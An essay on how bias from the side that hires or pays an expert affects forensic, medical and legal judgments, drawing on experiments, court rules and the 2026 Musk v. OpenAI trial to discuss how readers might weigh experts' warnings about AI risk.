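Researchers recruited psychologists and psychiatrists who assess offenders for the courts. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 of them took a free training course, and all but 10 came back three weeks later to score case files at $100 each. They thought they were helping to decide whether some sex offenders should stay confined after their sentences ended. A retired lawyer spoke to them for 15 minutes, telling half that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. All the experts then scored the same files, which came from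 real past cases. Four experts guessed that they were being deceived, and the researchers discarded their scores.

The experts used two common instruments. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) asks the scorer to judge traits such as whether a man is glib or superficially charming. The Static-99R estimates the risk that he will offend again and leaves less to the scorer's judgement. On the three main files, the prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores about three points higher, on average, than the defence's experts did. The scale runs to 40, and scores of 30 or more are usually considered dangerous. In 29 percent of pairings, the prosecution's expert scored more than six points higher than the defence's expert, which ordinary scoring error should produce in fewer than 3 percent. Psychologists call this tendency to favour the side that hired the expert "adversarial allegiance".

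*An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) reports gaps between prosecution and defence experts of 0.55 to 0.85 standard deviations on the PCL-R and 0.14 to 0.42 on the Static-99R. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher PCL-R score than a randomly chosen defence expert 65 to 73 percent of the time. For the Static-99R, the range would be 54 to 62 percent, not far from the 50 percent expected by chance. The gap was larger on the PCL-R, which leaves more to the expert's judgment, but two instruments are too few to prove that this was the reason.

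The side that hired the expert accounts for an estimated 7 to 15 percent of the variation in PCL-R scores on a file, so most of the variation has other sources. Murrie points out in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not every expert was biased.

The experiment also can't show that money caused the drift, because both sides paid the same. The experts may have wanted to please the lawyer, hoped for more work, or read the files with his view of the case in mind. Since none of the experts worked for a neutral party, the prosecution's experts may have scored too high, the defence's too low, or both.

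The experts did not notice that allegiance had affected them. When Murrie and Boccaccini sent the experts their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to allegiance, they tended to name people unlike themselves. Those in public service suspected private practitioners, older experts suspected younger ones, and newcomers suspected experienced experts.

In real cases the gap is about twice as large. Palo Alto University reports that in court proceedings over sex offenders, prosecution experts gave PCL-R scores of about 24 and defence experts about 18 for the same men. Experts in real cases spend much longer with the lawyers and often see different information. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, add that lawyers may choose experts who already lean their way. Such selection can't explain the experiment's three-point gap, but the experiment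 can't show how much of the courtroom gap comes from selection.

Experts also choose their employers. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whose requests they would accept in cases that could end in a death sentence. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. Another 42 said they would refuse all such work. The 18 opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone, averaging 2.0 against 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 9, where lower scores meant stronger opposition.

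### Two sides of one lawsuit

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments on non-experts who had only a small stake. The experimenters randomly assigned volunteers to play the plaintiff or defendant in a lawsuit and gave both sides the same case materials. The volunteers then guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading those materials, with a small bonus for a close guess. Plaintiffs still predicted larger awards than defendants did and thought larger settlements fair, a pattern psychologists call self-serving bias.

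Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that the bias comes from how people evaluate information once they know which side they are on. Each side gives more weight to the facts that help it, and pairs whose judgements are far apart often fail to settle. In one of the experiments, volunteers who learned their side only after reading the file disagreed much less.

The same bias appeared in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Professional training doesn't seem to remove it. Stark and Milyavsky note that earlier research found self-serving judgements of fairness in lawyers and law students who took on a client's case.

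### Later tests of allegiance

Later experiments have found allegiance less reliably. McAuliff and Arter asked 100 specialists in witness suggestibility to review a police interview with a five-year-old girl in a simulated abuse case. Some read an interview full of leading questions, and others read a sounder one. According to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, whose headline reverses the finding, experts planned testimony that favoured the side that hired them only when the interview was fairly sound. The side that hired them did not significantly affect how they rated the child's accuracy or the quality of the interview.

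Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, ran an online experiment in Germany in which 159 psychologists and psychology students judged whether an allegation of child abuse was credible. Each received a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer, or the court. On a scale from 0 to 100, those working for the defence rated the allegation about 7 points less credible than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer, but the difference among the three groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The experimenters had planned for at least 206 participants, so they could easily have missed a real difference of this size.

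When choosing the most important evidence, people working for the defence did pick more facts that went against the allegation, but the difference was small and only just significant (p = 0.047). They also rated the case as easier than people working for the court did, by 13 points out of 100. The defence's letter presented only the doubts, while the court's presented both sides. A novice who has followed only one camp's account of AI risk may likewise find the question easier than it is.

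Otzipka and Volbert also tested a remedy by having half of the participants list the evidence and mark whether each item fitted each of three rival explanations, but this did not significantly reduce the bias. Two other research teams had already tried to produce allegiance with the same set of letters, and only one succeeded. Short found allegiance among 82 people who read a police interrogation together with material from one side. In a second experiment, with 38 people, explaining the duties of an expert witness did not reduce it, but the sample was probably too small to detect a modest benefit.

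Murrie's experts met a lawyer, earned $400 and believed that the freedom of actual men was at stake. Otzipka and Volbert's participants filled in an online survey for a voucher worth five or seven euros. These differences may explain why the effect was so much weaker in the later experiments. Those experiments also gave participants arguments for the side they were assigned, so some may simply have found the arguments convincing.

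### Readers and jurors who learn about money

Most experiments on listeners keep the message the same and vary what people learn about the speaker. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, gave American physicians summaries of trials of three made-up drugs. There were 269 physicians, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012). The summaries varied at random in who had paid for the trial and how rigorous it was, for example how many patients it had and how many dropped out.

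The physicians recognised good methods and trusted the stronger trials more. But when a drug company had funded a trial, they thought it less rigorous, had less confidence in its results and were less willing to prescribe the drug. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the physicians marked down strong and weak trials by similar amounts. According to NEJM Clinician, they had the most confidence in trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency.

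Whether the physicians were too suspicious depends on how companies bias research. If companies get favourable results through careless methods, a rigorous trial deserves much less suspicion than a weak one. If they get them by choosing what to publish, good methods in a published trial don't protect against the bias, and it makes sense to discount rigorous and weak trials by a similar amount. Reviews of real trials fit the second explanation better, because they found that company studies were as rigorous as others on most measures but had more favourable results.

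The physicians knew that the trials were imaginary and that the researchers were studying funding disclosures, so they probably paid more attention to the funding line than a busy doctor would. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a later trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that naming the funder or a conflict had a large effect on their confidence. A moderate effect would be consistent with both results.

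Accusing a scientist of a conflict of interest may affect people more than disclosing the conflict in small print. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, showed scientific claims to 439 students and then to 199 other adults. Each claim came with an attack on its evidence, on the scientist who made it, or on both. Alleging a conflict of interest reduced belief in the claim about as much as alleging fraud or attacking the evidence. In a post about the experiments, Barnes and his colleagues asked others to repeat them with different materials.

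This looks like an overreaction, because a faked result is worthless as evidence, while a result from someone with a stake usually isn't. How large an overreaction it was depends on how bad the conflict sounded. The novice who went from 20 to 50 percent after an expert's warning should return to 20 if she learns that he made up his evidence, and fall to 28 if she learns that he is paid to warn. A survey could easily fail to detect the difference between those two drops. But if his stake is mild, so that he is still three times as likely to warn of a real danger as of an imaginary one, she should fall by only 7 points, and treating his conflict like fraud would be a serious mistake.

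Cooper and Neuhaus (2000), in *Hired Gun Effect*, ran three experiments in which mock jurors heard scientific testimony. The first varied how much the expert earned for testifying and how impressive his credentials were. Jurors saw highly paid experts who testified often as "hired guns" and regarded them less favourably whatever they said. Jurors also relied more on credentials when the testimony was in complex language. People who can't follow the science can use an expert's fee as a similar shortcut. Boccaccini and Brodsky surveyed 488 adults, who found expert witnesses most believable when the witnesses took no fee and had previously testified for both sides.

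High pay isn't by itself evidence of greater bias, since good experts also charge more. Murrie's experts were each paid $400 and their judgments still diverged, so a juror who looked only for large fees would have trusted most of them.

### Advisers who know that listeners know

Unlike these experiments, *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) let the speaker react to disclosure. One person estimated the value of a jar of coins from a distance, with advice from someone who had looked at it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate and others if it was high, and in some cases the listener was told which. Listeners who knew that an adviser was paid more for a high estimate generally did not discount his advice enough, and advisers exaggerated more when their interest was disclosed.

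Cain and colleagues give two reasons why advisers may exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict. The first, which they call moral licensing, is that an adviser who has declared his interest may feel that he has done his duty and that any mistake is now the listener's fault. The second is that he may expect the listener to discount his figure, so he raises it to compensate. Suppose the jar holds $20. An adviser who keeps his interest secret says $24, and the listener believes him. If he discloses it, he says $28 and she takes off $3, so her estimate is $25, which is further from the true amount. Disclosure would have helped her only if she had taken off more than the extra $4.

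*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested both mechanisms again and found one remedy for listeners, who discounted biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice on the same question. A novice can make this comparison for a company's test results if an independent laboratory has run similar tests, but not for a forecast in which everyone has a stake.

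Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that it works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, so the listener can safely ignore him. But one of Murrie's experts would truthfully say he was trying to be objective, and the listener would not know how much to discount his opinion. Cain has warned against relying on disclosure since 2005, so he has a reason to explain away results that contradict his view, but other researchers can check his claim by comparing the designs of the experiments.

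Advisers may also give better advice if they need people to come back. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make advice worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. However, a reputation for honesty depends on listeners eventually finding out whether the advice was accurate.

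### Whether listeners correct by the right amount

| Experiment | What listeners learned | Could the speaker react? | Was there a right answer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kesselheim and colleagues | Who paid for a trial | No | No | Less trust in strong and weak trials alike |
| Barnes and colleagues | An accusation against a scientist | No | No | A conflict hurt belief about as much as fraud |
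| Cooper and Neuhaus | An expert's pay and how often he testified | No | No | Jurors thought less of highly paid, frequent witnesses |
| Cain and colleagues | How an adviser earned his money | Yes | Yes, the coins in the jar | Listeners discounted too little, and advisers exaggerated more |

The experiments reach different conclusions about over-correction partly because they measure different things. The coin-jar experiment compares the adviser's exaggeration with the listener's correction in dollars, and the correction falls short. The other experiments measure how much learning of a conflict reduces trust, but they have no correct amount to compare the reduction with. Only Barnes and colleagues come close to showing over-correction, because they included fraud as a comparison. However, their participants were presented with an explicit accusation, which probably made them more suspicious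 than a disclosure would.

Attacks like those that Barnes and colleagues tested lowered belief by 0.39 to 0.68 standard deviations, and Murrie's experts diverged by 0.55 to 0.85 standard deviations on the PCL-R. These effects look similar in size, but the first is measured against the spread of readers' opinions and the second against the spread of experts' scores, so the similarity doesn't show whether the readers reacted correctly.

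We can roughly estimate from Murrie's results how a juror should treat a paid expert's score. A three-point gap at about 0.75 standard deviations implies that scores on the same side typically vary by about 4 points. If the truth lies halfway between the two sides, each side is off by 1.5 points on average. A juror who accepts one prosecution expert's score will typically be wrong by about 4.3 points, and one who subtracts exactly 1.5 points from it will still typically be wrong by about 4. Correcting for the conflict of interest hardly helps her, because most of the expert's error doesn't come from which side hired him. Ignoring him would deprive her of a fairly informative score.

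When many experts are on one side, their individual errors largely cancel out, but their shared drift remains. If a novice averages the scores of ten prosecution experts, her typical error is about 2 points without the correction and 1.3 with it. With 1,300 experts, it would be about 1.5 without the correction and close to zero with it. The stake therefore matters much more when she relies on the agreement of a large group, such as the 1,300 employees of AI companies who signed the open letter, than when she listens to one of them. This assumes that the experts form their judgments independently, which the signatories probably did not.

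### What carries over to AI risk

A forecast of extinction, like a score on the PCL-R, depends more on the expert's judgment than a score on the Static-99R does. Two researchers who agree on every published test can disagree about whether a system would seek power, much as two psychologists can disagree about whether a man is glib. McAuliff and Arter's results also suggest that allegiance is strongest when the evidence is neither plainly good nor plainly bad, as is most of the evidence on catastrophe. A novice therefore has more reason to discount an expert's overall estimate of the risk than a count of the tests a system failed. She should also look at which evidence the expert discusses, since two of the later experiments found allegiance in the evidence experts discussed and not in their ratings.

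Slow feedback makes matters worse. The people in Deck and Tracy's market could learn which advisers had misled them, but someone who estimates the chance of a catastrophe within a decade may never find out whether the estimate was sensible. It also matters that the experts didn't notice their own drift. Hubinger and LeCun may both be entirely sincere, but as far as anyone could tell, the psychologists who gave the same man different scores were sincere too.

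The size of the drift in Murrie's experiment can't be assumed to hold for AI. Those experts spent 15 minutes with a lawyer, while employees of AI companies and safety nonprofits spend years among colleagues who share a view, so their drift could be much larger. But the direction of the pressure is less clear in AI, because a company that sells it may gain from some warnings and lose from others, whereas a prosecutor obviously wants a high score. Part of the gap between the camps may also come from who joins each one, as among Neal's psychologists. Murrie's experts had also read identical files, while a company's researchers have seen systems that their critics haven't.

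The findings on listeners also need care when applied to AI risk. Sunita Sah and her colleagues found that disclosure can lower people's trust in an adviser while increasing the pressure they feel to follow the advice, as may happen when a patient would be embarrassed to refuse her doctor. Nobody reading a post by Coxon faces that pressure. Readers of the AI dispute also hear rivals criticise each other free of charge, while patients seldom seek a second opinion. Disclosure could still encourage strategic exaggeration, though. A campaigner who expects people to halve his estimate because of his donors has a reason to double it, and an executive who expects them to discount his reassurance has a reason to sound more certain than he is. Listeners who discount all campaigners or all executives by a fixed amount would then be unfair to those who reported their views honestly.

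Murrie's method would suit this dispute because it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. Researchers could pay AI experts to read the same set of safety tests, tell half of them that a company had commissioned the review and half that a campaign group had, and ask each expert to estimate the chance that the system is dangerous. The gap between the two groups would measure how much the client affects experts' estimates. Researchers could then show one expert's written opinion to members of the public, tell half that the company had commissioned it and half that the campaign group had, and see whether the readers' estimates differed by about as much as the experts' did.

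## How courts weigh experts paid by the parties

In England and countries that took their law from it, such as the United States and Australia, each side in a lawsuit usually hires its own experts, and no one in court assumes they are neutral. In 1901 Learned Hand, a young lawyer who later became a widely admired American judge, complained in the *Harvard Law Review* that when experts contradict each other, jurors must settle the very question they needed experts to answer. Hand wanted the court to appoint a neutral expert, or a board of them, to advise the jury on the science.

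### From exclusion to weight

Until the nineteenth century, common-law judges refused to hear any witness with a financial interest in the result, including the plaintiff and the defendant, because they thought such people would be tempted to lie. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham objected that the rule often silenced the only people who knew what had happened, and that a court which knows about an interest can allow for it. Parliament lifted the ban for most witnesses in 1843 and for the parties themselves in 1851, and American states did the same over the following decades.

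Since then, a witness's stake has mostly affected how much a jury should rely on the testimony, which lawyers call its weight. It rarely affects admissibility, which is whether the jury hears the testimony. A novice who refuses to listen to anyone with shares or donors is applying the rule that Parliament abolished.

### The judge's screening

American judges exclude some experts, but usually because the expert's reasoning is bad. The modern test comes from a case in which the families of two boys born with limb defects sued Merrell Dow, the maker of Bendectin. William McBride falsified data about this drug, which was sold elsewhere as Debendox. Published studies of pregnant women had not shown that it caused such defects, but the families' eight experts relied on animal tests, laboratory work and a new analysis of the published studies.

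In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), the Supreme Court told trial judges to check whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid and fits the case. It suggested asking whether the theory can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers and how widely the field accepts it. The Court recommended cross-examination and contrary evidence for challenging shaky evidence that passes this check.

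None of those questions is about money, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, added one that comes closer when the case returned to it in 1995. It asked whether the experts had formed their opinions through research independent of the litigation or in order to testify. None of the families' experts had studied Bendectin's effect on limbs before lawyers hired them for cases about the drug. That alone did not disqualify them, since they could have shown in other ways that their methods were sound, for example by publishing in a reviewed journal. They had not, and the families lost. The judges made an exception for fields such as fingerprint analysis, which exist largely to serve courts.

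Since December 2023, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has explicitly required the side offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements, including sufficient facts and a reliable application of reliable methods. The committee that drafted the change explained that many judges had wrongly left these matters to juries as questions of weight. The stricter rule still does not test an expert's motive, so a professional witness who has worked for one side for thirty years can testify if his methods are sound.

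The judge who screens the experts is usually a novice too. Chief Justice Rehnquist worried in Daubert that the ruling would turn judges into amateur scientists. A survey of 400 state judges, published in 2001, gave him some support, finding that only about one in twenty clearly understood what it means for a theory to be falsifiable. Federal judges did become stricter. In 1991, 75 percent said they had admitted all the expert testimony offered in their latest civil trial, and by 1998 the figure was 59 percent. But in both years they complained most about experts who gave up objectivity and argued for whoever had hired them, which the Daubert test doesn't screen for.

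### Disclosure, cross-examination and instructions

An expert hired for a federal civil case must normally sign a report before trial. It gives her opinions, her reasons and the data she considered. It also lists her publications from the past ten years, the cases in which she has testified in the past four, and what she is being paid. The other side's lawyers can use it to find out whether she always works for manufacturers, for example, and whether she published a different view before she was hired.

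An expert witness's fee can be large, but in most American states it can't depend on who wins, because a witness paid only if her side wins has a reason to say whatever will help it win. Shares in an AI company are more like this forbidden kind of fee than like an hourly rate. They can lose value if the public becomes alarmed about AI, whereas an expert paid by the hour keeps her money even if the jury rejects her testimony.

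Lawyers can then question her about her interests in front of the jury. In the leading American case on bias, United States v. Abel (1984), a man accused of bank robbery called a witness who said that the prosecution's main witness had planned to accuse him falsely. Prosecutors replied that all three men belonged to a secret prison gang whose members had sworn to lie for one another. The Supreme Court held that the jury could hear this, although the written rules of evidence didn't mention bias. It described bias as a relationship that might lead a witness to slant testimony "unconsciously or otherwise", which would cover Murrie's psychologists, who did not notice their own drift. The gang oath did not prove that the defendant's witness was lying, and the jury still had to decide whether to believe him.

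Finally, the judge instructs the jurors. Under the Ninth Circuit's model instructions, they may accept or reject an expert's opinion and should weigh it by her education, experience and reasons and by the other evidence. They may also consider any interest a witness has in the outcome, and the number of witnesses on a point doesn't necessarily settle it. Jurors get no guidance on how much to discount an opinion because the expert was paid, and Goldman's rule doesn't specify this either.

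### Appointing a neutral expert

Hand's proposal survives in Rule 706, which lets federal judges appoint their own experts. In 1993 Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, reported that only about one in five of the judges they surveyed had ever done so, most of them once. Judges generally thought the power useful, but they said that few cases needed it, they often saw the need too late, and neutral experts were hard to find and to pay. Many also didn't want to interfere in a contest they thought belonged to the parties.

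When judges did appoint an expert, the outcome nearly always matched the expert's advice. That may be because the experts were right, or because juries stop weighing the evidence once the court lends its authority to one witness. If the appointed expert is wrong, the parties have little hope of correcting the mistake.

It can also be hard to keep court-appointed experts neutral. In 1996 the judge handling thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists, who reported two years later that they had found no good evidence that implants caused connective tissue diseases. The women's lawyers complained that one of the four had had financial dealings with a manufacturer while he served, but the judge kept the report. Neutral experts on AI would be even harder to find, since almost everyone who understands the most advanced systems has a stake of some kind.

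### Duties to the court and joint testimony

English judges instead tried to change the duties of hired experts. In the *Ikarian Reefer* case (1993), insurers refused to pay for a ship that had run aground and burned off West Africa, claiming that the owners had arranged it. The judge, Peter Cresswell, thought that some experts had misunderstood their job, so he wrote a list of their duties. An expert should give the court an independent opinion and never act as an advocate. She should mention facts that count against her conclusion, say when a question is outside her field and tell the other side if she changes her mind. The Court of Appeal later overturned his findings about the ship but approved the list, and since 1999 the rules for English civil cases have said that an expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to whoever pays her.

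It is unclear whether the duty changes what experts say. Short's small experiment found no effect from explaining an expert's duties. In surveys by Bond Solon, a company that trains English expert witnesses, a substantial minority of experts have said that lawyers pressed them to alter a report. The surveys don't show how many gave in, or how often this happened before the duty existed. The duty to mention contrary facts is probably the most useful of Cresswell's items, because the other side can check whether an expert has left facts out, but nobody can check whether an expert feels independent.

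Australian courts went further and had rival experts testify together, which lawyers call concurrent evidence, or "hot tubbing". The experts first write separate reports, then meet, usually without the lawyers, and sign a statement of where they agree and disagree, and why. At the trial they take the oath together, and the judge leads them through the points in dispute. They can comment on each other's answers and question each other, and the lawyers question them as well. The Land and Environment Court of New South Wales often used the method, and English courts later adopted it for some cases.

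Judges who have used concurrent evidence, in which opposing experts testify together, say that it saves time and that experts exaggerate less when facing a colleague. A trial scheme in Manchester and a review by an Australian tribunal also produced favourable reports, but both relied mainly on participants' opinions. Nobody has compared similar cases assigned to either method, so nobody knows whether the decisions are more accurate. The Australian legal scholar Gary Edmond has argued that supporters of the method assume scientists will behave impartially once lawyers step back. A fluent or senior expert might also prevail over a more careful one. The experts' joint statement still seems valuable because it separates the facts on which they agree from those that need a decision. It therefore suits a novice better than a debate in which each speaker chooses the topics.

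### Statements against interest

Courts normally refuse hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts, because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. One exception covers statements so damaging to the speaker's own property, money or legal position that a reasonable person would have made them only if they believed them. It applies only if the speaker can't testify, for example because they have died or the law lets them refuse.

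The Supreme Court narrowed the hearsay exception for statements against interest in Williamson v. United States (1994). Police had found cocaine in a man's car, and he admitted his part in moving it but said that it belonged to someone else. The Court held that the exception covered only the parts of his confession that incriminated him. People who want to be believed often mix a damaging truth with a convenient lie, so the exception can't cover everything said alongside an admission. Similarly, when an AI executive admits that his technology could kill everyone and adds that his company is the right one to build it, only the first claim could be against his interest, and even that one may not be if alarm attracts investors.

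The federal exception covers statements that put the speaker's money or property at risk or expose the speaker to legal liability. The original draft also included statements that would expose the speaker to hatred, ridicule or disgrace, but Congress removed these. California courts accept them, so American law is divided on whether risking one's reputation is as good a sign of honesty as risking money.

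### Musk v. OpenAI

In 2026, a federal judge and jury heard a warning about AI catastrophe in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years as a nonprofit. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken promises to keep it a nonprofit, and he asked the court to remove both men from their posts and send more than $130 billion to OpenAI's charitable arm. OpenAI answered that he sued only after founding a competitor, xAI (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

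The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, let OpenAI question Musk about that motive. According to Daily Journal's *Musk's motives fair game in upcoming OpenAI trial, judge says* (2026), she said Musk wanted billions "to compete with OpenAI". In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), she allowed evidence of Musk's relationship with Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, because it bore on Zilis's credibility and her role as a go-between. She barred questions about whether Musk had used ketamine because OpenAI had no other evidence that he had, or of how the drug might have affected his memory. She also excluded the family litigation of one of Microsoft's experts because it had nothing to do with his opinions. In each case she looked for a connection between the personal fact and the testimony, which is what separates a fair question about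 motive from an ad hominem.

Musk's only expert on AI technology was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has studied AI for nearly fifty years and has long written about its dangers. He would have had an easy answer to the Ninth Circuit's question about independent research. OpenAI still tried to exclude all four of his opinions.

| Russell's opinion | OpenAI's particular objection | Ruling |
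|---|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | None beyond irrelevance and unfair prejudice | Allowed |
| Without progress in understanding and controlling AI, it poses substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and wider social effects | None beyond irrelevance and unfair prejudice | Allowed |
| Companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue human-level AI despite the risks | It rested on his say-so and an anonymous news article | Allowed |
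| If nobody deals with the risks, they could become catastrophic | It was speculative and unreliable | Excluded |

The judge allowed the third opinion, citing Russell's experience, which included helping to found the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. A hostile investigator would list that association among Russell's conflicts of interest.

The judge excluded Russell's opinion on catastrophe because of the estimates it relied on. His report cited other people's estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, and Musk's side confirmed that he did not adopt them as his own. An expert may not simply pass on what others have said outside court, because the opposing lawyers cannot question those people. She also found that the risk of such figures unfairly prejudicing the jury outweighed their usefulness.

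Reports differ on who made the risk estimates. Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site, reported that OpenAI's lawyer had attributed to Russell himself an estimate of 1 to 3 percent a year for ten years, or 10 to 26 percent over the decade. In an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Russell said he couldn't tell where several widely quoted estimates came from, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu's 25 percent. He argued that humanity would accept a risk closer to one in 100 million a year. Even 1 percent a year is a million times that, so his argument would still hold if the experts' figures were a thousand times too high. But it can't show that the figures are accurate to within a factor of a million, which a sceptical juror would have questioned.

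On 30 April, before the jury came in, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo tried again, telling the judge that "we all could die" because of AI, as NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports. She agreed that there were risks, but the case was about a charity's promises. AP's *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney in trial over company’s evolution* (2026) quotes her as saying that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". She added that another federal court might hold such a trial one day. She also remarked that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the dangers, and that people didn't want to put humanity's future in his hands. That was a criticism of Musk and had no bearing on whether the dangers were real. The limit on Russell's testimony doesn't mean that a court examined the danger and found it imaginary.

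### The questioning of Russell, Musk and Altman

Russell testified on 4 May. According to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026), he spoke of discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who develop psychosis, and warned that whichever company first built human-level AI would gain a growing lead over everyone else. Musk's lawyers paid him $5,000 an hour. The CSR Journal's *Stuart Russell Testifies for Elon Musk at $5,000/Hour, Highlights AI Risks*, a weaker source, says that this rate covered the first 40 hours and that he expected about $235,000 in all, a fifth of his income for the year. If so, he earned $200,000 for the first 40 hours, and about 23 more at $1,500 an hour would account for the rest. AI Law Wiki, citing The Verge, gives the starting rate as $4,000.

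Whichever rate is right, the jury learned more about Russell's stake than readers usually learn about a commentator's. The fee is a reason to discount what he chose to emphasize, but it can't explain his worry about AI. In March 2023, more than a year before the suit he testified in, he had signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most advanced systems. But Musk signed that letter too, and a litigant naturally hires an expert who already agrees with him.

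OpenAI's lawyers challenged the relevance of Russell's testimony. He was not there to assess OpenAI's safety policies, and according to eWEEK's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026), the cross-examination narrowed the legal value of what he said. He acknowledged that each AI company individually feels it has to be in the race. He had also described a "tension" between safety and the pursuit of human-level AI, but that tension could exist even if OpenAI had kept every promise it made, so a juror could believe him completely and still not know which side should win.

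Musk fared worse when he testified that OpenAI couldn't be safe because it sought a profit. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked what he knew about its safety work and mentioned its "safety card", an informal name for a company's report on a model's abilities and test results. Musk asked why it would be a card. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) points out that xAI publishes its own version and calls it a model card. The next day Savitt asked whether Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and X were all run for profit. Musk said yes, and that all of them benefited society. His answers did more to undercut his claim that profit rules out safety, which he had made on his own authority, than a reminder that he was rich.

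Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* recounts that Musk's lawyers later confronted Altman with former colleagues' testimony about his honesty and with OpenAI's dealings with companies he held a stake in, including the chip maker Cerebras and the fusion company Helion. He replied that he believed he was honest and trustworthy. Few interviewers could have pressed him as far, because they can't make a guest answer under oath.

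On 18 May the nine jurors took about 90 minutes to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* gives the time limits as three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jury's verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Savitt said the finding confirmed that the suit was a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk, who announced an appeal, called it a "calendar technicality", according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, and said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. A finding about dates supports neither claim, because the jurors did not have to decide whether anybody had broken a promise. They also did not decide whether Russell was right about AI.

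### What works outside a courtroom

The trial could test Musk's and Altman's accounts because both sides had to hand over evidence by law. Jurors saw hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and meeting notes, as well as Brockman's diaries. The judge also set time limits. When Musk asked her to stop OpenAI from calling three experts whose testimony he thought repetitive, she answered that neither party could dictate how the other used its time. In public debate, companies choose which documents to release, the side with more money can buy more attention, and commentators don't speak under oath.

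A jury must also reach a verdict, and the burden of proof settles the case when the evidence is evenly balanced. A reader can leave a question open, but a legislature can't quite do that, since passing no law about AI is also a choice, and someone will suffer if that choice is wrong.

Readers can still borrow some of the courts' habits, and one of the best is the ban on passing on other people's opinions. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent is his own, and an interviewer could ask him how he arrived at it. A commentator who quotes it can't defend it. Coxon's report that people who build AI privately fear it would face a similar objection in court, although he can at least testify to what he heard. Gonzalez Rogers applied the same rule to exclude the posts in which a former OpenAI executive gave his reasons for leaving. But she allowed testimony from two former board members, Helen Toner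 and Tasha McCauley, about their article in *The Economist*, because they were answering under oath for their own words.

Readers can also look for something like an Australian joint statement. If a company's researcher and one of its critics have written together about what they agree on, that is more useful than separate interviews with each. A legislative committee that invites an accelerationist and a safety researcher to testify could require them to file a joint list of agreed and disputed points a week beforehand, then spend the hearing on the disputed ones.

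Committees could also have witnesses fill in a form modelled on the federal rule for experts' reports. The US House of Representatives already makes private witnesses disclose federal grants and foreign government payments related to the subject of a hearing. That would reveal little about most people who testify on AI, whose stakes are usually shares, salaries or foundation grants. The new form would also cover these, and earlier testimony on the same subject.

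Official panels on AI have begun to set their own conflict-of-interest rules. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. Like Wiersma and colleagues, the rules count ties other than money as conflicts. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and the limit on shared employers guards against colleagues agreeing only because they have the same incentives. Disclosure alone doesn't settle who should step aside or when.

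The EU's AI Act is stricter about money from the industry. Members of the scientific panel it created to advise the EU's enforcers on general-purpose AI models must be independent of any company that provides AI systems. They may not take instructions from anyone, and each must publish a declaration of interests. The independence rule does not mention campaign groups or their donors, so a researcher funded by a grant from Coefficient Giving could qualify while an Anthropic engineer could not. Excluding companies' employees while admitting their critics may be right, because the panel helps regulate the companies. But a reader should check the members' declarations before treating the panel as neutral on how dangerous AI is.

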